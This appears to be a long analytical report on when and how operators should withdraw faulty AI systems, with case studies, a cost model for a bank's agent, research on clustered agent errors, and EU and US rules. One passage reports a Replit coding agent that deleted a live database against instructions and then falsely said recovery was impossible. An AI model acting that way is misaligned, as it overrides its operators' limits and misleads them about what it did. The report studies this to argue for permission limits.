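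Clinical software can be harder to remove because hospitals build it into their routines. Epic, which supplies electronic patient records, had a model in several hundred American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After independent researchers found flaws in the model, Epic rebuilt it with different inputs and a different definition of what it was predicting, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data. Johnson and colleagues treat this as a repair rather than an abandonment. Software still made the predictions, but each hospital would have to test its own version because good results elsewhere were no longer strong evidence that it would work there.

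### What remains after a system is off

Johnson and colleagues found that most owners never went back to the decisions their abandoned systems had made. For example, employers did not reconsider the applicants their software had rejected, and Oregon did not reopen the child welfare investigations it had closed. England's reissued grades and Idaho's settlement, which restored people's original care budgets, were exceptions.

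In Michigan, a proper correction took years of work. The state completed its review two years after the automatic decisions ended and refunded $20.8 million. The people it had accused sued in 2015, and their case went to the state's supreme court twice before a $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). A court gave its final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), more than eight years after the system stopped accusing people. More than 3,000 people share the money, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, a notice from Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, the law firm that represented them.

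Reviewing old cases requires experienced staff, who may also be the people doing the system's work by hand. An operator that counts only new cases when it plans a withdrawal will have too few people to review the old ones.

*AI Debris* sorts the lasting effects of a withdrawn system into six kinds:

- damaged trust in the organisation;
- unresolved responsibility for what happened;
- loss of human skill;
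- corrupted data;
- procedures that still follow the system's logic;
- continuing disadvantage for the people it harmed.

Corrupted data is the easiest to overlook. An organisation often stores a system's outputs in the same records as facts that people have checked. In the pharmacy chain, three weeks of faulty approvals would look the same as correct ones. If the supplier trained its next model on past approvals, the model could learn that the dangerous pair of drugs was acceptable. With a record of software versions, the chain could find those approvals and leave them out of the training data.

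Procedures can also preserve a fault if a manager removes a risk score but keeps the form, categories and threshold that staff built around it. The evidence for this is thin. *AI Debris* cites Amazon, which built a tool to rate job applicants between 2014 and 2017 and abandoned it after it learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". A reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018. No independent account shows whether recruiters' habits changed, and *AI Debris* acknowledges that any lasting influence on Amazon's hiring is an inference.

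From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used software that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of which had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some went bankrupt, and youth services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. The government resigned in January 2021. It offered families €30,000 each in compensation, but in 2021 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received a payment.

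Officials also contributed to this harm by choosing to demand the money back and treating small mistakes as fraud. This makes the case more useful as a guide to what remains to be done after a withdrawal. The tax authority could stop using the risk scores immediately, but the debts stayed on families' accounts until officials cancelled them one by one.

A product that one customer withdraws can also stay in use elsewhere. Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would happen. A month later its maker renamed itself Geolitica. Palo Alto had dropped the program too, but public records showed that dozens of other American cities had contracts for it, many of them previously undisclosed. When one customer switches off a product because of a fault that also affects others, the supplier may not tell them.

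## When is withdrawal less harmful than leaving the system on?

Handing work back to people stopped some harm in Michigan and England, but the people who took over also did harm. An operator can compare the harm from the system with the harm from people before deciding whether to withdraw it, provided it measures both in the same unit. Money is a convenient unit, as long as the operator counts what an error costs everyone and not only what the operator will have to pay.

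Leaving the system on costs the number of cases, multiplied by the system's error rate, multiplied by the harm per error. Withdrawal has three costs:

- the errors of people who are out of practice;
- the harm to people whose cases nobody handles;
- the cost of switching twice, once to human operation and once back.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank's AI agent handles 10,000 customer requests a day, such as requests to dispute a payment or change an address. It has started to make harmful errors, for example by sending a customer's money to a stranger, and engineers need 30 days to repair it. Each harmful error costs $20,000 on average.

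The bank's staff can handle 40 per cent of the requests. They make 2 harmful errors per 10,000 requests for the first ten days and 1 per 10,000 after that. Each unhandled request costs $5, mostly in customers' time.

| Cost of a 30-day withdrawal | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Staff errors, days 1 to 10 | 40,000 requests × 2 per 10,000 × $20,000 | $160,000 |
| Staff errors, days 11 to 30 | 80,000 requests × 1 per 10,000 × $20,000 | $160,000 |
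| Requests nobody handles | 180,000 × $5 | $900,000 |
| Switching off and on again | | $200,000 |
| Total | | $1.42 million |

If each harmful error costs $20,000, 71 of them would cost as much as withdrawal. The agent would handle 300,000 requests in 30 days, so withdrawal costs less only if the agent would make more than about 2.4 harmful errors per 10,000 requests.

The break-even error rate is well above the staff's monthly average of 1.33 per 10,000. A manager who compared only error rates would withdraw an agent that makes 2 errors per 10,000, which would cost $220,000 more than leaving it on. Most of the cost of withdrawal comes from requests that nobody handles, so the break-even rate depends heavily on how many go unhandled and how much each one matters.

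| Change to the example | Break-even rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 |
| The repair takes 10 days | 3.3 |
| The repair takes 90 days | 2.1 |
| Staff can take every request | 1.7 |
| An unhandled request costs $1 | 1.2 |
| An unhandled request costs $20 | 6.9 |

An average loss per unhandled request, such as $5, needs checking because it can hide a few serious cases. If one unhandled request in 10,000 comes from a customer who cannot block a stolen card and loses $20,000, those customers account for $2 of the $5.

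The bank should hand requests to staff only if the harm staff risk causing is smaller than the harm of leaving the requests undone. Otherwise, it should stop the service. Staff errors cost an average of $4 per request in the first ten days and $2 later, both below the $5 cost of leaving a request undone. If a harmful error cost $100,000, those averages would be $20 and $10, and customers would be better off waiting for the repair.

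### Estimating a rate from a few errors

The bank does not know the agent's true error rate. Suppose it finds 3 harmful errors in the latest 10,000 requests. That is above the break-even rate, so on this evidence alone the bank would withdraw the agent. But an agent with a true rate of 1.33 per 10,000 would make 3 or more errors in about one in seven batches of this size.

The bank can combine its evidence from before the incident with the new evidence by using a gamma distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible error rate is. Two numbers determine the curve's shape, and they work like a count of errors and a count of cases. If the earlier evidence is equivalent to 1 error in 20,000 cases, the bank adds the new 3 errors in 10,000 and gets 4 in 30,000. The curve's average is then 1.33 errors per 10,000 cases, and there is about an 8 per cent chance that the true rate is above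 break-even.

At the average error rate, leaving the agent on for 30 days would lead to 40 harmful errors and cost $800,000, which is $620,000 less than withdrawal would cost. The bank can work out in advance how many errors would make withdrawal the less harmful option.

| Harmful errors found in 10,000 requests | Average estimate per 10,000 | Chance that the true rate is above break-even |
|---|---|---|
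| 0 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 8% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 29% |
| 7 | 2.7 | 58% |
| 10 | 3.7 | 89% |

The average passes the break-even point at seven errors. If the bank only wants to minimise its expected cost, it can base its decision on the average and ignore the 8 per cent chance. Learning the exact rate before deciding would save it about $22,000 on average, so a long and expensive study would not be worth it.

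The weight given to the earlier evidence matters much more. If the bank gave it only a tenth of the weight, treating it as 0.1 errors in 2,000 cases, the average would be 2.6 errors per 10,000 cases and withdrawal would be the better choice. Two managers who agree on all the costs and on the three errors can therefore reach opposite decisions if they disagree about how much weight to give tests from before an update.

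The bank can also underestimate or overestimate the rate of harmful errors. If it detects only half the harmful errors in the latest batch, the average rises to 1.6 per 10,000 and the chance of exceeding break-even doubles to 16 per cent. If it starts looking because of a bad day and counts only that day, it will overestimate the rate. It should count every request since the last change to the system.

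### Withdrawing only the risky cases

Suppose all the harmful errors occur in the tenth of requests that involve accounts with two owners. The agent makes about 13 harmful errors per 10,000 such requests, and staff have time to handle all these requests.

Over 30 days, staff would handle 30,000 of them and make 4 harmful errors, which would cost $80,000. Switching this small part of the work to staff would cost another $50,000, for a total of $130,000. The break-even rate is therefore about 2.2 harmful errors per 10,000. The agent's rate is far higher, and leaving it on for these accounts would cost $800,000. Restricting it would save $670,000, although a full withdrawal would cost more than it saves.

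Joint accounts may be harder for people too, but staff could make up to 12.5 harmful errors per 10,000 on them before the restriction stopped reducing harm. The restriction would also reduce harm as long as joint accounts carried at least about a sixth of the risk.

It is harder to tell whether the pattern is real. If errors were spread evenly across accounts, the chance that all three would fall on joint accounts would be one in 1,000. That is strong evidence if engineers already suspected joint accounts, but weak evidence if an analyst checked dozens of features, such as account type, branch, language and hour, until one matched. Three errors will nearly always have something in common.

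### Harms the rule handles badly

To estimate an average harm of $20,000, the bank must have some idea of the worst outcome. Suppose one error in 1,000 exposes every customer's records and costs $50 million, and that only the agent has enough access to make it. This adds $50,000 to the average harm per error and raises the expected cost of leaving the agent on from $800,000 to $2.8 million. Withdrawal is then the better choice, but the bank can learn almost nothing from three ordinary errors about whether such an error is possible.

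If a harm has no clear upper limit, or nobody can undo it, the bank should not wait to measure an error rate before acting. It knows what reversing a withdrawal would take, but it cannot make leaked records private again. The least disruptive response is often to remove the agent's permission to take the irreversible action and leave the rest of its work alone. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of when people should take over from AI agents, recounts how a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. A limit on its permissions would have prevented the deletion, whatever its error rate.

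The estimate of 1.33 errors per 10,000 requests assumes that the three errors were independent, but one defect may have caused all of them. If every such defect produces three errors, the bank should count 2 events in 30,000 requests instead of 4 errors. The average then rises to 2 errors per 10,000, and the chance that the error rate exceeds break-even rises from 8 to about 32 per cent.

Past errors are a poor guide to what adversaries will do, because they come mostly from customers who were not trying to cause any. A thief who finds wording that makes the agent release money will use it as often as they can. In the example, 31 successful thefts a month, or about one a day, on top of the expected 40 errors would make withdrawal worthwhile. A bank that knows a working method is circulating should act without waiting for the monthly error count to rise. It should also check whether the same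 trick works on its staff.

The rule also adds together the harms to different people. It treats 4,000 customers who each lose $5 worth of time as equal to one person who loses $20,000. Some people would accept that trade, and others would say that no number of small delays justifies a serious injury to someone who never agreed to the risk. An operator can partly meet this objection by limiting the risk to any one person, whatever the total harm, as the FAA does for passengers.

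The calculation can also go wrong in a more ordinary way, when the operator leaves out harm that other people bear. Suppose the bank pays only $2,000 of each $20,000 loss but bears the full cost of unhandled requests in lost business. Withdrawal then saves the bank money only above 19 errors per 10,000, eight times the break-even rate when everyone's losses are counted. The bank's staff can make this mistake in good faith by using the figures in its accounts.

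### Deciding before anyone knows the cause

An operator often cannot tell whether its AI system caused an incident, but it doesn't need proof to withdraw the system. Suppose the bank's agent makes 10 harmful errors per 10,000 if it is at fault and 0.5 if something else is. Leaving it on for 30 days would cost $6 million if it is at fault and $300,000 if it is not. Withdrawing it would cost $1.42 million, which is less than the expected cost of leaving it on if the chance that the agent is at fault is above about 20 per cent.

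That chance is hard to estimate accurately. On 10 November 2026, the FAA extended an AI tool called SMART to the airspace of all 22 of its air traffic control centres. Three days later it halted departures across the United States.

The FAA's SMART system combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict where air traffic will become congested. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that specialists near Washington send its recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to controllers to consider. House Democrats had already asked for an audit in October because they were concerned that controllers had had little say in the system's design and that it might invent safety information.

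In its first statement on the ground stop, the FAA reported communication problems at several centres but gave no cause. When a reporter pointed out the timing, the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, replied "We're looking at that" (Tangermann, 2026, *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*). SMART's maker quickly denied any connection.

The timing alone did not establish that SMART had caused the ground stop, however damning it looked. The previous nationwide ground stop was in January 2023. If such stops happen about once every four years, the chance that one falls within three days of a particular launch by coincidence is about one in 500. But that is not the chance that SMART was not the cause, which also depends on how likely the tool was to cause such a failure. If engineers had put the chance of an advisory tool bringing down the communications network in its first three days at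 one in 100,000, coincidence would still be 200 times more likely. A network as large as the FAA's also changes constantly, so nearly any failure will happen soon after some change that people could blame.

That evening the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, ruled out SMART as the cause, though officials were still investigating the underlying cause. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that he did so because the tool is not connected to the two main systems controllers use to track aircraft. Investigators can rule out a system before they find the cause if that system had no way to produce the failure. Duffy's reason was good but incomplete, because a tool that only collects data can in principle still overload the network that carries that data.

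Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) gives the FAA's account of 16 November. About 1,000 connection attempts hit the network every four to five seconds, disrupting radar and radio at 17 of the 22 centres. Investigators found excess traffic at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blocked both sites, and the network stabilised.

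Blocking the sites worked like an experiment, because the failure ended when the contractor removed the suspected source. If the FAA had also switched off SMART in the same hour, some people would have credited that for the recovery. An operator that doesn't know the cause should record the time of every change and make changes one at a time if people are safe in the meantime.

On 1 December the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a fuller explanation, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). A technician from L3Harris had failed to install a new router at El Dorado on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, unaware that the fibre-optic line he was connecting to was faulty. He forced the change through, which set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line. L3Harris instead described an incompatibility between two types of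 router, made worse by a recent upgrade from copper to fibre.

These accounts differ on how much blame the technician deserves, which is still unresolved. Duffy blamed L3Harris the next day, and his department asked its inspector general to investigate the company, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). But both accounts place the failure in the network, and neither involves SMART.

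The FAA's statement of 16 November was right about SMART but less reliable about the rest. The agency blamed old equipment and said modernisation was not responsible, but Bedford's account begins with a technician installing new equipment as part of that modernisation. Before the failure, the government was asking Congress for $30 billion to replace the old systems, and afterwards it asked for $50 billion. Officials had an interest in which system people blamed, so the traffic records and the effect of blocking the two sites deserve more weight than their assurances.

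The ground stop was disruptive. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. It was still the right decision on the evidence, because controllers were losing radar and radio while about 3,500 aircraft were in the air, all of which landed safely.

Switching off SMART would have caused little disruption by comparison. In its Washington trial, the tool had rerouted 180 flights and saved each an average of ten minutes, and most traffic managers had worked without it until that week. Weak suspicion can justify an action that disrupts little, but only if the action could plausibly help. While investigators were still looking for the root cause, the FAA took precautions against the suspected path of the failure. It disabled the function that had spread the signals, both on the routers where the trouble began and on about 60 similar ones.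 It also paused new installations of the suspect routers, according to Scripps News' *FAA temporarily stops router installations connected to air travel stoppage* (2026).

Other failures that week were less directly connected with AI. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had outages, and so did an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked them to badly installed security patches. AI models were finding flaws in software faster than engineers could test the repairs. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help with the patches, on top of 3,000 of its own staff.

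AI found the flaws, and people installed those patches quickly because they feared attackers using AI. Knowing whether a human or an AI caused the outages doesn't help a bank decide what to change. If the bank withdrew the tool that finds the flaws, they would remain for attackers to find. Installing patches more slowly would address the failure more directly, but it would give attackers more time. The bank has to compare the harm of a bad patch with the harm of a late one.

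### When one error makes the next more likely

The estimates for the bank assume that the agent's error rate is steady. It may not be during a long task, because the agent works partly from its own earlier output. For example, if the agent misreads a software test result, it may edit the wrong file, and the output of that edit can lead to another mistake.

Yan and colleagues model this with a Hawkes process, a type of model that seismologists use for aftershocks. They distinguish state incidents, in which the agent gets a fact about its project wrong, from action incidents, in which it tries something invalid. The rate of each type at a given moment is its ordinary rate plus whatever remains of the effect of every earlier incident. In symbols:

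λᵢ(t) = μᵢ(e) + Σⱼ Σₖ φᵢⱼ(t − tₖ, e)

Here λᵢ(t) is the rate of incidents of type i at time t, and μᵢ is the ordinary rate. The sums run over both incident types j and every past incident k of type j, which happened at time tₖ. The function φᵢⱼ gives the amount that a past incident of type j still adds to the rate of type i, which shrinks as time passes. The variable e is the effort put into checking the agent's work, and more effort lowers the rate.

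Suppose an agent normally makes one error every ten hours, a rate of 0.1 per hour. Each error adds 0.3 to the rate, and this addition halves every hour. The rate is therefore 0.4 just after an error, four times the usual level, and falls to 0.175 two hours later if no others follow. On average, each error directly causes about 0.4 more, and those can cause others, so an ordinary error leads to a cluster of about 1.8 errors, including the first.

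Yan and colleagues looked for this pattern in two sets of records. AgentLogs contains logs of coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. In one log, an agent tried to open a file at the wrong location after five minutes, and three minutes later it wrongly reported that part of the setup was missing. The second set comes from ODCV-Bench, a test in which agents carry out tasks with conflicting goals and rules. For each set, the researchers compared a model that accounts for past incidents with one that doesn't, using sessions or runs that were not used to fit either model.

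| | AgentLogs | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 163 sessions with 161 incidents | 950 runs with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions |
| What the models predicted | When incidents happen | Whether each decision fails |
| Gain from using past incidents, in log-likelihood | 10.0 | 4.2 per 1,000 decisions |
| 90% interval | 3.0 to 17.6 | 1.9 to 7.0 |

Log-likelihood measures how probable the events that happened were under a model. The AgentLogs comparison used 52 incidents in 78 sessions, so a gain of 10.0 is roughly equivalent to raising the probability of each incident by 21 per cent. Past incidents therefore improved prediction only modestly.

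The analysis was exploratory. The researchers tried other versions of the model before choosing this one, and the error labels were provisional. The intervals account for neither. The gain also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because a difficult task produces many errors even if none affects the others, and no model can adjust for everything that makes a task difficult. This matters for withdrawal because a person who takes over and corrects the first error prevents the rest if one error causes the next, but will struggle too if the task is simply hard.

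Yan and colleagues cite experiments that give more direct evidence. When researchers inserted mistakes into a model's earlier steps, it became less accurate on later ones. This happened with models of different sizes, but not with the tested versions that reason at length before answering. Agents built on these reasoning models may therefore be less affected.

Yan and colleagues then used a simulation to study when a person should take over. In it, a person or an AI runs a project, and control can pass between them. Human control costs more, but the person can check the work, which weakens the effect of past incidents. A learning program chooses how much checking to do and how urgently to hand over control. Its memory of recent incidents fades at several speeds, and its score rises with project quality and falls with operating costs, risk and switching.

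The results below are for projects that began under AI control. A burst means at least three incidents within an eighth of the project's length.

| Simulation | Time under human control | Incidents per project | Chance of a burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.4% | 5.4 | 46% |
| Error clustering 0.5 times baseline | 0.9% | 5.6 | 46% |
| Error clustering 1.5 times baseline | 73.6% | 5.1 | 39% |
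| Human work at 0.75 times baseline cost | 76.0% | 5.1 | 37% |
| Human work at 1.25 times baseline cost | 13.7% | 6.2 | 57% |

When errors clustered strongly, the program kept people in charge for most of the project, and there were slightly fewer incidents than when errors clustered weakly. When human work became more expensive, the program used it much less and incidents increased. Raising the fixed cost of human work from a quarter below baseline to a quarter above it cut human time from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent. An operator that slightly misjudges this cost could therefore choose a very different policy.

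Higher switching fees tended to keep whoever was already in charge in place. When the fee for each switch doubled, the share of time under human control fell from 46.4 to 43.0 per cent in projects that began under AI control, but rose from 58.4 to 82.5 per cent in those that began under human control. An operator facing high switching fees could therefore stay with human or AI control largely because it started that way.

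The program scored better than leaving either the AI or a person in charge throughout. It closed about 93 per cent of the gap between constant AI control and a benchmark with full information about the simulation, and about 75 per cent of the gap between constant human control and that benchmark. Its memory of recent incidents seems to have helped, since without it the program did worse than constant human control in projects that a person began. The same memory did not help two other learning methods.

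All these results about control are synthetic. The researchers chose the costs, the strength of the clustering and the effect of checking, and no real team has followed the policy. The simulation assumes that the supervisor notices every incident immediately, and it leaves out skill decay. It also excludes emergency stops, and Yan and colleagues leave critical incidents to an immediate override outside the model. The program sets only how likely a handover is at each moment, not exactly when it happens, and even at the highest setting the wait averages about 3 per cent of the project.

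The evidence from the logs also concerns much shorter periods than a withdrawal. In the AgentLogs model, the effect of an error fades over timescales of 0.8 to 3.2 minutes. This could justify having a person check an agent's next few steps after a mistake, or restarting the task with a clean record. It is not evidence that an error on Monday makes one on Thursday more likely, so clustering of this kind cannot by itself justify the bank withdrawing the agent for 30 days.

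## Who can order a withdrawal, and what do the rules require?

In practice, at least four parties can stop an AI system, and each has evidence that the others lack, so none of them has all the figures that the bank's calculation requires. The table shows this for the pharmacy chain.

| Party | What it can switch off | What it knows best | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, which supplies the software | The faulty version, for every customer at once, if it controls the software remotely | How the system works, and the errors its customers report | Whether a customer has people to take over |
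| The operator, here the pharmacy chain | Its own use of the system, in some branches or all | Its staff, its queue and which patients cannot wait | Whether other companies have the same problem |
| The pharmacist on duty | A single approval, or the system in one branch | The case on the counter | Whether the error is part of a pattern |
| The regulator | Supply or use across a whole market | Reports from many companies | Whatever companies have not reported |

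If the supplier built its product on another company's language model, that company is a fifth party, and it can change or retire the model without knowing that pharmacies depend on it. By contrast, Waymo both develops and runs its robotaxis, which helped it restrict them on the day one drove into a flood.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains detailed duties to stop, correct and withdraw "high-risk" AI systems, but most of these duties do not apply yet. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, lending, education or public benefits, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system that did the job of Michigan's fraud software would be high-risk, but the bank's customer-service agent probably would not be, even though it can send money to a stranger.

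The Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly than an operator would. Withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply, so every copy already installed can keep running. Recalling it means getting it back from customers or disabling it. The closest legal term for withdrawal to human operation is suspending use.

Developers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can reject an output, choose not to use the system, or interrupt it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a stop button or similar procedure must halt the system "in a safe state". For a lift, that could mean stopping at a floor with the doors open. A safe state is harder to define for a queue of prescriptions, which can safely wait a day but not a month.

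The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a developer to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think breaks the Act. This duty depends on a breach of the rules rather than on harm. If the developer learns that the system also presents a risk, it must investigate the causes at once and inform the authorities.

The operator's duty comes closest to requiring a withdrawal to human operation. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an operator must "suspend the use of that system" and tell the supplier and the authority if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The operator does not have to establish the cause first, so the duty can apply early in an incident, when the cause may still be unknown.

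Article 26 has no exception for cases where stopping the system would do more harm than leaving it on, and it sets no conditions for switching the system on again. An operator could therefore have to suspend a system even if its own figures indicated that leaving it on was better. The operator might argue that EU product law covers only dangers beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for a product's purpose, and that a system that makes fewer errors than the people who would replace it poses no such danger. Courts cannot test that argument until the duty to suspend applies.

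### Reports and orders from the authorities

The developer of a high-risk system must report a serious incident, such as a death or grave damage to someone's health, to the national authority. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets a deadline of 15 days after the developer learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has 7 days to take appropriate measures.

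Together, the ordinary limits allow 22 days before the authority acts. California took the same time to suspend Cruise's permits after the crash. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o about two days after concluding that the update was misbehaving. Reports filed on this timetable can help an authority review a company's response or warn other users, but the company will usually have made the early decisions alone.

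Article 73 also bars a developer, before it informs the authorities, from investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. This does not prevent anyone from switching the system off. A developer that restores an earlier version should keep an exact copy of the faulty one, because without it, engineers may never be able to reproduce the error.

A national authority can evaluate any AI system that it has sufficient reason to think presents a risk. If it finds a breach, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days, according to the European Commission's *Article 79*. If the company does too little, the authority can itself ban or restrict the system. The European Commission's *Article 82* also lets the authority demand measures against a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is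 still dangerous.

### What applies in December 2026

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament has since updated.

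| Duty or power | Who holds it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build in a way to stop the system (Article 14) | Developer | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall (Article 20) | Developer | The same dates |
| Suspend use (Article 26) | Operator | The same dates |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Developer | 2 August 2026, though probably without effect until the dates above |
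| Order correction, withdrawal or recall (Article 79) | National authority | 2 August 2026 |
| Request restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model (Article 93) | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |

Incident reporting probably has no effect yet because it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. National authorities can already use Article 79, but they must find a breach before ordering a withdrawal. Until December 2027, most AI systems have few duties to breach, mainly transparency rules and bans on particular uses. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that bans on "nudifier" apps and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. An authority could therefore order such an app off the market today, but it would struggle to do the same with a hiring tool that makes too many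 mistakes.

Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer, because a system already in use when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage thorough repairs. Redesigning a faulty system after an incident may bring it under the Act, while making a small patch or restoring an earlier version may not.

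### Does the Act require a human fallback?

No provision of the Act requires an operator to have people who can take over the work. Under *Article 15* (European Commission), developers may make a high-risk system robust through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". *Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that a fail-safe plan lets a system safely interrupt its own operation, which stops its errors but doesn't get the work done.

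Operators must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but those people may not be able to do the system's work themselves. A clerk who is good at spotting odd decisions among the 500 benefit claims an AI system handles each day may be able to decide only 20 a day by hand. An operator could therefore meet every duty in the Act and still have nobody who can do the work when it has to suspend the system.

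Requiring the same fallback of everyone has drawbacks. If an employer's tool for ranking job applicants fails, recruitment can usually wait a few weeks, and a standby team would waste money. The Act leaves operators free to organise their own resources. This freedom is harder to defend where people depend on the service every day, as in hospitals and benefit offices, and lawmakers could have required a fallback only in those cases.

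### The Commission and general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have a different supervisor, the European Commission. Since August 2026 it has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model where this is "necessary and appropriate" (European Commission, *Article 93*). If the developer refuses, the Commission may fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office can discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

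Article 93 does not require the Commission to find out what the model's customers would do without it. Thousands of businesses might lose the same model on the same day, including some that had no trouble with it. If they all tried to hire temporary staff or switch to the same competing model, many of their fallbacks would fail at once. A restriction that gives safety-critical customers more time would avoid some of that harm.

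The July amendment also made the AI Office the only supervisor of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can order these systems off the market and will receive incident reports for the high-risk ones. Outside companies that use the systems remain under their national authorities, so one incident may involve two regulators, one responsible for the developer and the other for the company using the system. A national authority that suspects the developer can ask the AI Office to step in, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

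Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not cover this separate duty.

### American frameworks and reporting laws

The United States has no general law requiring companies to withdraw a dangerous AI system. Its best-known guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Organisations that follow it assign people and set up mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. NIST also recommends that organisations safely stop deployment when severe harm is occurring or imminent, until they can manage the risk.

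NIST's companion playbook suggests reviewing plans for backup systems that would keep the business running, so on this point it goes further than the AI Act. But the framework is voluntary, so a company can adopt it, never test its backup, and face no penalty from NIST.

State laws on frontier AI focus on reporting. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include losing control of a model, if this results in death or injury. The law does not require the developer to take the model out of service after an incident. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027,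 sets a 72-hour limit for reports.

California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, and to consider the damage a shutdown could do to critical infrastructure. The AI Act's provisions on stopping systems do not address such damage.

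### Stop functions in automated trading

Since 2018 the EU has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately on every market they use. The firms must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be able at all times to reach someone who does, so the decision does not depend only on people whose job is to make money from the trades.

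The trading rules also require a firm to have other ways to manage its remaining orders and positions after it stops an algorithm, and to be able to shut the algorithm down without disrupting the market. The firm must test these arrangements every year. These requirements are close to the fallback duty that the AI Act lacks, although trading is an easier case because most firms can stay out of the market for a day without hurting anyone.

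The American broker Knight Capital had no quick way to stop sending orders on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed new software on seven of eight servers, and the eighth still contained old code that sent out orders without recognising when customers' requests had been filled. Knight sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Nobody had established which version was safe, so staff looking for the cause removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old code too.

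The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million for breaking a risk-control rule that was already in force. The legal duty to have controls did not ensure that Knight's controls worked, which is a good argument for the annual tests.

### What AI companies promise about deployed models

The safety policies of frontier AI companies mostly concern decisions before release. OpenAI's board, for example, has a safety committee that can delay a launch. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the company must stop development or withhold a model when the risk is too high. Neither measure helps customers who already depend on a model.

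Anthropic made a clearer promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a deployed model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, and temporary measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would "de-deploy" it and substitute a model below the danger threshold, which would be a version rollback. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that relies less on fixed conditions for stopping and more on published plans and risk reports.

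Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made a broader commitment in 2025 when they signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to keep supplying a model only while its systemic risks are acceptable, and otherwise to restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code is much weaker than an airworthiness directive, in which the regulator sets a condition for every affected aircraft.

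These policies also cover only a narrow range of harms. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, its framework covered dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-improving AI. The rollback was a product decision outside that framework. Most incidents an ordinary operator will face, such as wrong payments or bad medical advice, also fall outside these policies.

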